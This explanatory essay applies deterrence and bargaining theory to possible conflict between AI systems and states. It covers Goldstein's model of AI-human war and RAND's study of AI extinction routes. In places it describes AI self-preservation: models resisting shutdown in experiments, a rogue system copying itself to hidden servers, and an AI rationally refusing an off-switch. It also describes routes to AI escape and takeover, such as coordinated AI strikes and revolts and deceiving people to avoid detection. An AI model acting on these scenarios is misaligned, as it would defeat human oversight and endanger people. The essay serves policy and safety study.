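# What AI systems would need to threaten a state, and whether deterrence applies to them

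## Background: threats to states, parity and deterrence

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making the act look worse than leaving things as they are. Rulers have used it for as long as there have been armies, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists studied how two countries that could destroy each other might avoid doing so. Writers on artificial intelligence now borrow that theory. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes research on cyberspace and AI as an emerging fifth wave of deterrence scholarship. The earlier waves began with work on the atomic bomb and more recently covered terrorism.

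The borrowing has caused some confusion, because "AI and deterrence" can mean at least three things.

### Three questions under one name

One question is whether an AI system could itself come into conflict with states, and whether threats would deter it. Suppose a model that runs software for an electricity company copies itself to servers its developer does not control, then uses its access to the grid to block attempts to shut it down. The government would have to decide what it could threaten, and whether a threat would help.

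Separately, a state that leads in AI could use its lead against another state. If its AI could locate all of a rival's missile submarines from sonar and satellite data, it might strike first without fear of retaliation. Experts disagree about whether AI would have this effect. Lonergan cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that nuclear deterrence would hold because AI may help militaries deceive their rivals as much as detect them.

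The last question is whether states can deter each other's AI projects. One government might threaten to sabotage any data centre that another uses to build an overwhelmingly capable system. The best-known proposal of this sort is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

When a state threatens another state, the target is a government of people, with cities and lives to lose. If the target is an AI system instead, it is unclear whether the software has anything comparable to lose. An argument that is sound in one case can therefore fail in the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to begin by checking whether a proposal treats humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor.

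### Ability and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work of people across most of the economy, including work that takes long planning. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend. A rogue AI is a system responsible for a loss of control.

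An AI system's capability and the degree to which humans control it can vary separately. A fairly weak system can go rogue and do little harm, and a superintelligence could stay under the firm control of a government that uses it against its neighbours. As a rule of thumb, the Federation of American Scientists treats threat as intent multiplied by capability, so a system poses no threat of its own if it lacks either a harmful aim or the ability to act on one.

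An AI system might develop harmful aims because of how it is trained. Developers train models on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as high ratings from evaluators, and a capable system may learn to satisfy the stand-in in ways nobody intended. Some researchers add that systems with very different final goals could all try to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because both help with almost any goal. In controlled experiments, some models have resisted shutdown or tampered with the conditions of their own evaluation, but critics reply that the artificial settings and explicit goal prompts may have encouraged this behaviour. Whether a system would have hostile aims is a separate question from what it could accomplish.

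### Four levels of threat to a state

The capability an AI system would need depends on the harm in question. It might disrupt a state's services, coerce its government, defeat or replace that government, or kill the population. These harms differ greatly, though people often conflate them.

Disruption is the easiest way to threaten a state, and ordinary malware has caused it. In 2017, NotPetya spread automatically across connected networks and caused damage far beyond its original target, but it did not bring down any government.

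Coercion takes more than damage, because the target has to decide to give in. Most later work on deterrence uses a distinction the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He separated brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of the opponent's wishes, from the power to hurt, which gives the opponent a reason to comply. He used the bombing of London in 1940 to show that hurting people may not coerce their government. The bombs might frighten Londoners into fleeing, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work, and a few casualties were not going to change his decisions. An AI system that blacked out a region would face the same problem. It would have to make a demand and convince the government that the blackouts would continue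 if the government refused and stop if it complied.

Defeating a state is even harder. Schelling observed that everyone accepted that the Soviet Union might destroy people and buildings in Chicago, but nobody believed it could take the city. To replace a government, the victor must hold territory and either get large numbers of people to do the necessary work or have another way to get it done. Force alone is a poor way to get people to work, because it can remove or confine them but cannot make them cooperate.

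Another way to threaten a state is to kill nearly all of its population. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara (1967) estimated that 400 weapons of about a megaton each would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He offered this as proof that the United States could end the Soviet Union as a functioning society, but such an attack could have left most Soviet citizens alive.

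These four levels are not strictly ordered. Jewish insurgents in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British by force, but on Schelling's account the fear and frustration they caused eventually swayed British decisions. A pathogen might kill millions without giving whoever released it the means to govern anything. An AI system's ability to do one of the four things is therefore weak evidence of its ability to do the other three, and the claim that "AI could threaten a state" is close to meaningless until someone specifies the threat.

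Strategic parity is a balance of power in which neither side is sure to win and fighting would do both great harm. It matters because a system far weaker than the states it faces has little reason to fight them, while one far stronger may not need to bargain. The bargaining model of war makes this more exact by describing when two sides can find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Parity also depends on which abilities are compared. Schelling pointed out that opposing strengths may cancel each other out but the power to hurt does not. Two sides cannot both conquer each other, but each may be able to cause the other terrible pain. An AI system could therefore be much worse than a state at holding territory and still come close to parity in the damage it could do.

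### What deterrence requires

A defender can deter an attack by denial, which means making it unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate afterward. A government worried about attacks on its power grid could use denial by installing backup controls that aren't connected to any network, or punishment by threatening to find and destroy the attacker's computers. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, reports that most classic studies consider denial more reliable. Forces in an attacker's path are visible and already committed, whereas an attacker can always convince itself that the defender won't carry out a threatened punishment.

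Both methods work on one comparison. As Schaub (2009) puts it, the target weighs the expected value of defiance against the expected value of compliance, and deterrence succeeds when defiance is worth less. In a simple form, the target holds back if

pB − qC < V

where p is the chance that the act succeeds, B the benefit if it does, q the chance that punishment follows, C the cost of the punishment, and V the value to the target of holding back. Denial lowers p. Punishment raises q or C.

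As a hypothetical example, let B be 100, p 0.5, C 50, q 0.8 and V 20. Acting is then worth 50 − 40 = 10, less than the 20 from restraint, so the target holds back. If q drops to 0.5 because the defender may fail to identify the attacker, acting is worth 50 − 25 = 25 and deterrence fails. Deterrence also fails if q stays at 0.8 but V falls to zero because the target expects to suffer whatever it does.

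Schelling and his successors set conditions for deterrence that correspond fairly well to these terms.

To be deterred, a target must value something that the threatener can harm. Schelling's example was a driver who tries to force his way through a junction by threatening a collision. The threat works only if the other driver cares about his car or his limbs, notices the danger and is in control of his own vehicle. Schelling added that it "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". He was writing about people, but this limit is the central difficulty in applying his theory to machines.

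The target must also receive the threat and believe it. Mazarr traces the failures over Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990 partly to American reluctance to say clearly what the United States would do. The target has to believe that the defender has both the means and the will to act. This perception can differ a good deal from the real balance of forces, and aggressors have attacked plainly stronger defenders. Carrying out the threat may even be ruinous for the threatener. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, called it a paradox of deterrence that this need not matter much, provided the target believes the threat.

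Deterrence by punishment depends on knowing who attacked. Theorists of nuclear war could mostly assume that the victim would know who had fired the missiles. That assumption fails in the grey area between peace and war, with its proxies and cyber operations. Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, notes that punishment is less straightforward there unless the defender can accurately identify the guilty party. Deterrence by denial avoids this problem because a well-protected system frustrates an attacker even if nobody learns who it was.

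Finally, a threat deters only if it carries an implied promise that the target will be spared for complying. The prospect of certain death, as Schelling says, leaves the victim with no choice to make. Mazarr's survey gives this condition more weight than the popular picture of deterrence does. He finds that states often go to war because they feel cornered, as Japan did in 1941, and that a sufficiently desperate state may be almost impossible to deter. Threats work best when combined with reassurance. All of this evidence comes from the conduct of governments, however, and how much of it applies to an AI system is debatable.

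### Nuclear deterrence and the trouble with defence

Mutual assured destruction is the best-known example of deterrence by punishment. McNamara defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise attack. When two rivals both have this ability, each knows that it would be ruined if it started a nuclear war.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. For this reason, in 1967 the United States kept its weapons spread across 1,000 underground missile launchers, 41 submarines carrying another 656 launchers, and about 600 bombers, about 40 percent of which were on high alert, so a single attack was unlikely to destroy them all.

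Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. McNamara (1962), in his *"No Cities" Speech*, presented a version of it as humane, arguing that if Moscow attacked NATO, American retaliation should aim at military forces and spare civilians. But a country able to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons might be tempted to do so first. McNamara soon played down counterforce. By 1967 he was using "first-strike capability" to mean the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, and he insisted that the United States must never let an opponent acquire it.

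McNamara and others thought missile defence, meaning systems that detect and intercept missiles or warheads in flight, was dangerous, and his figures help to explain why. American forces on alert carried about 2,200 weapons, and 400 delivered weapons would do the damage he described. Suppose the Soviet Union had a defence that could stop half of all incoming weapons. If the United States launched its full alert force, 1,100 weapons would get through, far more than enough to deter. If a surprise attack first destroyed four fifths of the American weapons, the remaining 440 would still be enough without a Soviet defence, but with one only 220 would arrive. (The interception and destruction rates are invented for illustration.) A defence that is nearly useless against an opponent's full force could therefore be effective against a depleted one, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

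In public, McNamara put more weight on the arms race. In remarks reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system would drive the Soviet Union to build enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. According to the U.S. State Department's Office of the Historian, he had opposed Nike-X, a proposed American missile defence, within the government on the same grounds, arguing that Washington would spend many more billions for no real gain in protection. He also made the case at a summit in June 1967 to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as bemused.

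Five years later the two governments wrote the idea into law. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, signed in Moscow in May 1972, barred either side from defending its whole territory. Each could keep two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. According to the official American summary, the purpose was to leave each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through. Not everyone thought this vulnerability was worth accepting. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that President George W. Bush gave Russia notice of American withdrawal on 13 December 2001.

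The treaty is relevant to AI because it defined a missile defence by its function, countering missiles in flight, so that it would also cover technologies not yet invented (U.S. Department of State, 1972). Besides intercepting missiles, an attacker could defeat retaliation by finding and destroying the weapons before launch, or by disabling the leaders and communications that would order their use. Freedman dates serious worry about command systems to the 1970s, and adds that an attacker would need great confidence that its victim could no longer respond at all.

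### What the evidence can establish

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, with different uses. Formal theory, mostly game theory, shows what follows if the parties have certain goals, strengths and information. It can expose a bad inference, such as from "AI is growing stronger" to "war is likely", but it cannot show that any real system has the goals the model assumes. Feasibility studies use engineering and logistics to estimate how much electricity, machinery or time a given attack or defence would take. They are useful for finding bottlenecks, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone, or any AI system, would attempt the attack.

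Capability tests record what a particular model did in a particular set-up. A success shows that the task is possible under those conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence that it is impossible, since a newer model or better tools may succeed, and some models can recognise that they are in a test. Real incidents don't have this artificial setting, but they are few, nobody controls the conditions, and the company whose system caused the incident often holds most of the records.

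Crisis exercises put officials, or language models playing officials, in a fictional emergency. They help show which options people overlook and how they misread one another. But nothing real is at stake for the players, so the share of exercises that end in escalation is not an estimate of the chance of war.

Arguments from nuclear strategy draw on decades of careful thought and a large historical record. That record contains no nuclear war between the superpowers, but the reason may be deterrence, luck, or simply that neither side wanted to attack. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that much disagreement about AI policy comes from the analogy a writer picks at the start. A writer who starts from the hydrogen bomb will tend to expect weapons that can be counted and an attacker who is easy to identify, but neither may be true of AI.

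## Theory: when AI systems and humanity would fight rather than bargain

Most disputes between states never become wars. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that each would prefer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, published in *AI and Society*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) asks whether the same is true of disputes between AI systems and people. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally, because the conditions that let governments settle their disputes may be missing. He takes his framework from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which asks why governments fight when they know beforehand that fighting is wasteful.

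### Which AI systems the argument covers

Goldstein limits his argument to AGI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically by predicting what others will decide and planning around it, and have what he calls a human-level degree of power.

Conflicting goals could arise in the ways described earlier. Strategic reasoning requires planning, some understanding of what others believe, and awareness of one's own situation. Goldstein cites studies from 2022 to 2024 that found a fair amount of each in the AI systems of the time.

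The power requirement, Goldstein's version of parity, matters most. It excludes much weaker systems, and also much stronger ones, which would have no more reason to negotiate with people than people have to negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Goldstein focuses on the wide range between them, where a hostile system could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or chemical and biological terrorism but would face hard choices about whether to fight.

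A system could meet this definition and still be no match for a state such as France, because it would need only the abilities of a capable person. To come close to parity with a state, AI systems would have to act together in large numbers, and it isn't obvious how they could do that without a government.

Goldstein replies that AI systems could build institutions gradually. They might begin by going on strike at companies that employ AI workers, then pool money for things that benefit them all, such as research into AI capabilities. They could use online polls to make joint decisions, cryptocurrency to hold funds without a government's help, and cyberattacks to punish systems that stopped cooperating. Later they might pay for forces to protect one another, and those forces could eventually hold off a small state. Very large AI corporations might gain similar power through business.

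Goldstein also argues that a war doesn't need two governments. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems might fight as guerrillas inside an existing country, much as an ethnic group with few rights might. Weak states would be the most exposed, and a successful revolt in one of them could produce a state run by AI. He intends his analysis to cover a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union, company or government made up of different AI systems.

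The step-by-step route looks slow, and strikes and AI-run police forces would give governments plenty of warning. Most of the steps also depend on people letting them happen. A swarm of copies of one model is more worrying, because the copies might share goals without any need for polls or police.

### Why a deal should usually exist

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. War destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. A's expected payoff from war is therefore p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). The two payoffs add up to 1 − d, so together they lose d by fighting.

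Now consider a deal that gives A a share x and B the remainder. A accepts if x is at least p(1 − d). B accepts if 1 − x is at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so B will agree to an x no higher than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer a deal to war when

p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

This is the bargaining range. Its upper limit works out to p(1 − d) + d, so the range is exactly d wide. (Goldstein's preprint misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's war payoff. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, has the correct limit for the same model.)

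Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If the whole is worth 1, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than with war.

Fearon's own version subtracts a separate cost for each side, which gives a range from p − cA to p + cB. In his example, two players can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. He measures costs relative to the stakes, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost of war even if it expects little damage.

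Superior strength alone does not remove the reason to bargain, because a deal exists at any odds. If war destroyed a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2) and the AI side had a 0.99 chance of winning, both sides would still do better with a deal than with war if it gave the AI side between about 0.79 and 0.99 of the pot. Goldstein's comparison with ants depends on d falling towards zero as one side pulls ahead. If d were 0.01, the same AI side would refuse any share below 0.98, and peace would save only a hundredth of the pot.

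Fearon gives two main explanations for war. The sides may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually bad between AI systems and people. He adds that such a war would be hard to limit once it began, because the two sides would share few focal points.

### Disagreement about who would win

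The calculation so far assumes that both sides agree on p. Let a be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and b be B's estimate of A's chance. A now demands at least a(1 − d), while B concedes at most b(1 − d) + d. No deal is possible when A's demand exceeds B's limit, which happens if

a − b > d/(1 − d)

When d is 0.2, the critical gap is 0.25. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A demands at least 0.56, B offers at most 0.52, and they fight. If A put its chance at 0.6 instead, it would accept 0.48, and they could reach a deal even though they still disagreed. Pessimism on both sides makes a deal easier because each side expects less from war.

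The more destructive the war, the more disagreement a deal can survive:

| Share of the pot that war destroys | Largest optimistic gap that still allows a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

If war would destroy half the pot, two sides that were each certain of victory could still agree on an even split.

Goldstein expects AI systems and people to disagree widely about their odds of winning, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Uncertainty alone would not make them disagree, since two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. He therefore adds that AI systems and people may analyse evidence differently, that each may bluff, and that people are likely to be overconfident. Some leaders may see AI systems as tools that could never fight back. In the example with d at 0.2, a government certain of victory would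 concede at most 0.2, so any AI side that put its own chance of winning above one in four would fight.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows why two sides may be unable to avoid a war by talking. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI system whose best weapon was an undiscovered flaw in a country's software would be in the same position, because engineers would fix the flaw if the system demonstrated it.

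Political scientists disagree about whether optimism can cause war between fully rational sides. Rational actors with the same information should reach the same estimate, and an opponent's willingness to fight is information too. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war under certain conditions, one of which is that war starts only if both sides prefer it to a settlement. Goldstein cites their paper to support his point about overconfidence, although its main result counts against that point.

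Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the proof leaves out how beliefs lead to war in practice. A side that is unsure of its opponent's strength may rationally make a low offer, risking war in return for better terms if the opponent accepts. In a version of the reply titled *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, they argue that two of the proof's assumptions are implausible and that optimism can cause war if either is relaxed.

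The proof covers rational sides, so it does little to answer Goldstein's concern that people and AI systems would draw different conclusions from the same evidence. But Fearon treats such differences as limits on rationality, so they cannot support Goldstein's conclusion that war may break out even if both sides choose their best strategy. Goldstein needs the commitment problem to support that conclusion.

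### Power shifts and preventive war

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. A side that expects its chance to fall may attack while it still has the advantage, which is called preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and Germany's decision to fight in 1914, which some scholars argue was meant to stop the growth of Russian power.

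Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a new pot worth 1 in each of two rounds, and the winner of a war in round one gets both pots. War destroys 20% of whatever is at stake. The AI side's chance of winning a war is 0.2 in round one and 0.9 in round two.

If humanity fights now, it expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from each pot, or 1.28 in total. If it keeps the peace, the AI side can offer it at most the whole pot in round one, worth 1. By round two the AI side can dictate terms, and humanity gets only what it could then expect from war, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is worth at most 1.08, so humanity attacks.

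If the AI side's chance of winning rises only to 0.5, humanity can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in round two. Peace is then worth up to 1.4, more than the 1.28 humanity can expect from fighting in round one. Fighting is better for humanity only if the AI side's chance rises above 0.65.

Even in the version that ends in war, both sides would prefer some deals to fighting. If humanity took all of the first pot and half of the second, it would get 1.5 and the AI side would get 0.5, more than the 0.32 that the AI side expects from an immediate war. But by round two the AI side could expect 0.72 from fighting and would have no reason to settle for 0.5. Humanity can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the AI side's promise to keep the deal. This is why Fearon attributes preventive war to the inability to commit rather than to growth in power as such. He points out that the declining side fears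 the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack.

The figure of 1.08 depends on Fearon's assumption that the rising side sets the later terms. If humanity could make the final offer instead, it would keep 0.28 of the second pot, and peace and war would each give humanity 1.28.

A two-round model also makes peace look easier than it would be over a long period, because the first pot is half of everything at stake. Powell analyses the same problem with endless rounds, where a single pot hardly matters. He finds that if both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows whenever the jump in power exceeds d/(1 − d), even if the declining side makes all the offers. This is the same limit as for disagreement. When d is 0.2, the limit is 0.25, so a jump of 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, would lead to war even though it did not over two rounds.

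The advantage of striking first can have a similar effect. In Powell's model, striking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f. If both sides are patient, no settlement is safe once 2f exceeds d/(1 − d). An AI system might have such an advantage if it could copy itself to hidden servers before anyone tried to shut it down. A government might have one if it could cut power to the data centre before the system made any copies. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself. He does not find European leaders reasoning that one side would always want to attack, even in July 1914, when they had extreme views about the value of striking first. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of workable deals and make other problems harder to solve.

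Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large power shifts towards AI. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves at an accelerating rate. He considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous.

His evidence for both the steady and the sudden gains comes from training results and benchmark scores, but he argues elsewhere in the paper that there is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. A model could improve sharply at mathematics without becoming more dangerous to a state if it is limited by its access to factories or weapons.

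### Self-improvement and off-switches

Some disputes are especially hard to settle because the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, and a bloody war followed. Fearon reports that one of their main reasons for refusing was the fear that Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

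Goldstein sees two equivalents in bargaining between AI systems and humanity. AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, but each improvement would strengthen them in the next negotiation. People might want AI systems to have an off-switch, but a system that accepted one would lose much of its power to resist later demands.

With an off-switch, people would be the ones unable to make a believable promise. Suppose an AI system accepts a working switch in return for a guaranteed 0.3 of the pot. Its chance of winning a war then drops to nearly zero, and nothing forces people to keep giving it that share. A system that understood this would refuse the deal, even if the people offering it were sincere.

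Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would produce a limited power shift. This seems too strong. Powell describes later work by Fearon in which two sides bargain over territory that affects their chances in war. They never fight if small concessions change those chances only slightly. When war destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, fighting is certain only if the chances jump by at least d/(1 − d). By that logic, governments and AI systems might be able to negotiate over a few percent more computing power each year, even if they could not agree on unrestricted self-modification.

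Goldstein cites the same work to show that sudden gains from training are especially dangerous. According to Powell, though, the result concerns power that changes hands through the bargain itself. The resulting peace is also uneasy, since each new demand leaves the other side just short of fighting.

An off-switch is harder to divide, because either it works or it doesn't. Fearon lists indivisible issues as a possible third cause of war, but he finds this less convincing than the other two because governments can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Powell goes further, arguing that even if the prize can't be divided, the two sides could draw lots for it, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, and avoid the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser may not honour the result. An AI system that could win a war seems unlikely to let people switch it off because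 it lost a draw.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model treats each side as a single actor, but humanity is divided, and Powell shows how a division within one side can cause a war that the side as a whole would avoid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government has a 0.7 chance of defeating a group of AI systems in a war that would destroy 0.2 of the pot. If the government's side were unified, it should accept any share above 0.56. But suppose the ruling party has a 0.3 chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 0.9 chance after a victory, and that the party in office gets four fifths of the country's share while the other party gets one fifth. War is then worth about 0.41 to the ruling party. The best settlement the AI side would offer gives the country 0.76, which is worth only about 0.29 to the party, so the party chooses war. Goldstein similarly worries that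 leaders might attack AI systems as a diversion once those systems have displaced many workers.

The AI side might be just as divided. A deal with one system would not bind another company's model, or even that system's next version. Division would weaken the AI side but also make its promises less reliable.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each would take half the prize for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. That is reasonable for most governments, which want to keep what they have, but it may not be for an AI system. Suppose a system valued a share x at x³, so that half the prize was worth only an eighth of the whole to it. With even odds and d at 0.2, it would refuse any share below about 0.63, while humanity would concede no more than 0.6. Powell's draw by lot would still be better for both than war, but it would again depend on the loser keeping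 its word.

An AI system might also pursue its goal without ever treating people as parties to negotiate with. Goldstein's argument applies only to systems that reason strategically, which excludes systems like this but does not make them any less likely.

The model also simplifies power to a single number, p. An AI system with little ability to conquer but great power to hurt, in Schelling's sense, would have a low p and a high d. If p is 0.05 and d is 0.6, the bargaining range runs from 0.02 to 0.62, so an AI side with almost no chance of winning might extract more than half the pot.

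War may also damage one side far more than the other, since a pathogen that killed millions of people would leave servers untouched. Fearon's model handles this better than a single d because it gives each side its own cost of war. If the AI side's chance of winning, p, were 0.3 and war cost it 0.02 and humanity 0.4, the range of possible compromises would run from 0.28 to 0.70, nearly all of it above p.

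Keeping the peace often has a cost that the basic model leaves out. Powell notes that a state may prefer war if the cost of deterring an opponent forever exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A government that had to watch every large data centre indefinitely might come to think the same way about AI.

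Even if all the assumptions held, nobody could use the model to calculate how likely a war is. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein has good reasons to think that certain factors would make war more likely, but his claim that the chance is significant is a judgement.

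### Whether near-parity would last

Two parts of Goldstein's argument are in some tension. He limits it to AI systems near parity with humanity, but he also expects their power to grow very quickly. If an AI side's chance of winning rose from 0.05 to 0.95 in a few months, the period of near-parity might end before governments had recognised it, let alone negotiated.

The theory would still matter if the two sides were evenly matched only briefly, because the incentive for preventive war comes earlier. In the two-round example, suppose the AI side's chance of winning is 0.05 now and will be 0.9 later. Attacking now is worth 1.52 to humanity, while peace is worth at most 1.08, a wider gap than when the AI side started at 0.2. Humanity gains most from attacking when AI is weakest, and a war at that stage might involve little more than turning off some computers. Taken at face value, the model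 supports shutting down dangerous systems early more than it predicts a war between equals.

Governments might still not act, because they don't expect the shift, fail to act together, or expect AI to make them richer. The two-round example excludes that last possibility by fixing the size of the pot. If peaceful development made the second pot 3.5 times as large, and a war now would forfeit that growth, humanity would get 1 + 0.08 × 3.5 = 1.28 from peace, the same as it would get from war in the original example. Large economic benefits could therefore persuade people to accept a steep loss of power.

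Near-parity could last much longer if AI improved slowly, or if states used AI to strengthen their defences at about the same rate. Both sides would then have time to learn about each other and bargain, and Goldstein's analysis would apply more directly.

### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement, Goldstein recommends tests of the capabilities that would matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He would also like developers to build systems that analyse evidence roughly as people do, so that both sides reach similar estimates.

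Better measurement would not always prevent war, because disagreement about the odds is not the only cause. In the two-round example, humanity attacked even though both sides knew all the odds. Accurate tests could even lead to an earlier war by showing governments that a large jump in AI capabilities was coming.

Learning more about an opponent's aims can also make conflict more likely. Powell observes that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, then became readier to fight as it grew confident that it could not satisfy him. Tests showing that an AI system had unlimited aims might also push governments towards conflict, and the governments might be right to fight.

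Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems, which would limit the power shifts that cause the commitment problem. AI systems might have reason to agree. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because doing so may spare it a preventive attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason.

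A cap would be hard to enforce, however, because every developer would have to respect it and governments would need some way to detect hidden progress. A limit on the speed of growth would also only delay the shift. If both sides looked far enough ahead, they would consider the whole expected rise, not just the next year's.

Some of Goldstein's other proposals aim to make peace more valuable. He favours trade between people and AI systems, and he and Peter Salib have proposed property and contract rights for AI that would make that trade easier. He also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, because many scholars believe that democracies almost never fight one another.

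He would also make it harder for AI systems to act together, by encouraging developers to build them in many different ways and giving each system a strong loyalty to a particular country. He takes the idea from Schelling, who observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. But this approach conflicts with the goal of a lasting settlement, because AI systems that could not coordinate well enough to fight probably could not coordinate well enough to keep a collective promise either. Governments would then have to make and enforce a separate deal with each one.

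## Feasibility studies: what an AI system would need, and what a state could do in return

The bargaining model represents each side's chance of winning as a number. That number depends on what machines, materials and people an AI system would need to do serious harm, and what means a government would have to stop it. Several of the best-known feasibility studies come from RAND, an American research organisation that helped to develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

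### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to the survival of the human species. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they considered whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They worked out how an AI system might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

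The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists three ways the researchers considered that AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI system might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. None of these led to extinction. Even if an AI system launched all the world's 12,000 or so warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

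Pathogens were harder to dismiss. The study could not determine whether they present a likely extinction risk, but it did not rule one out. Vermeer goes slightly further in Scientific American, saying that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the attacker would have to find and kill them some other way.

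The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable. The study calls this a true extinction threat but finds it unclear what AI would contribute, since anyone with enough chemical plants and secrecy could do the same.

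To carry out any of these plans, the study concludes, an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computer-controlled machinery such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to avoid detection

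Vermeer writes that an AI system would fail if it lacked any one of these requirements. The third, the ability to operate without people, is on the list because a pandemic would kill the staff of power stations and data centres long before it reached the last survivors. An AI system that depended on those staff would stop working before it finished its task.

The study mostly considers one method at a time, which probably makes extinction look harder than it would be. According to The Sociable, the researchers accept that a determined attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres. A small population that survived both might die out in the next natural disaster.

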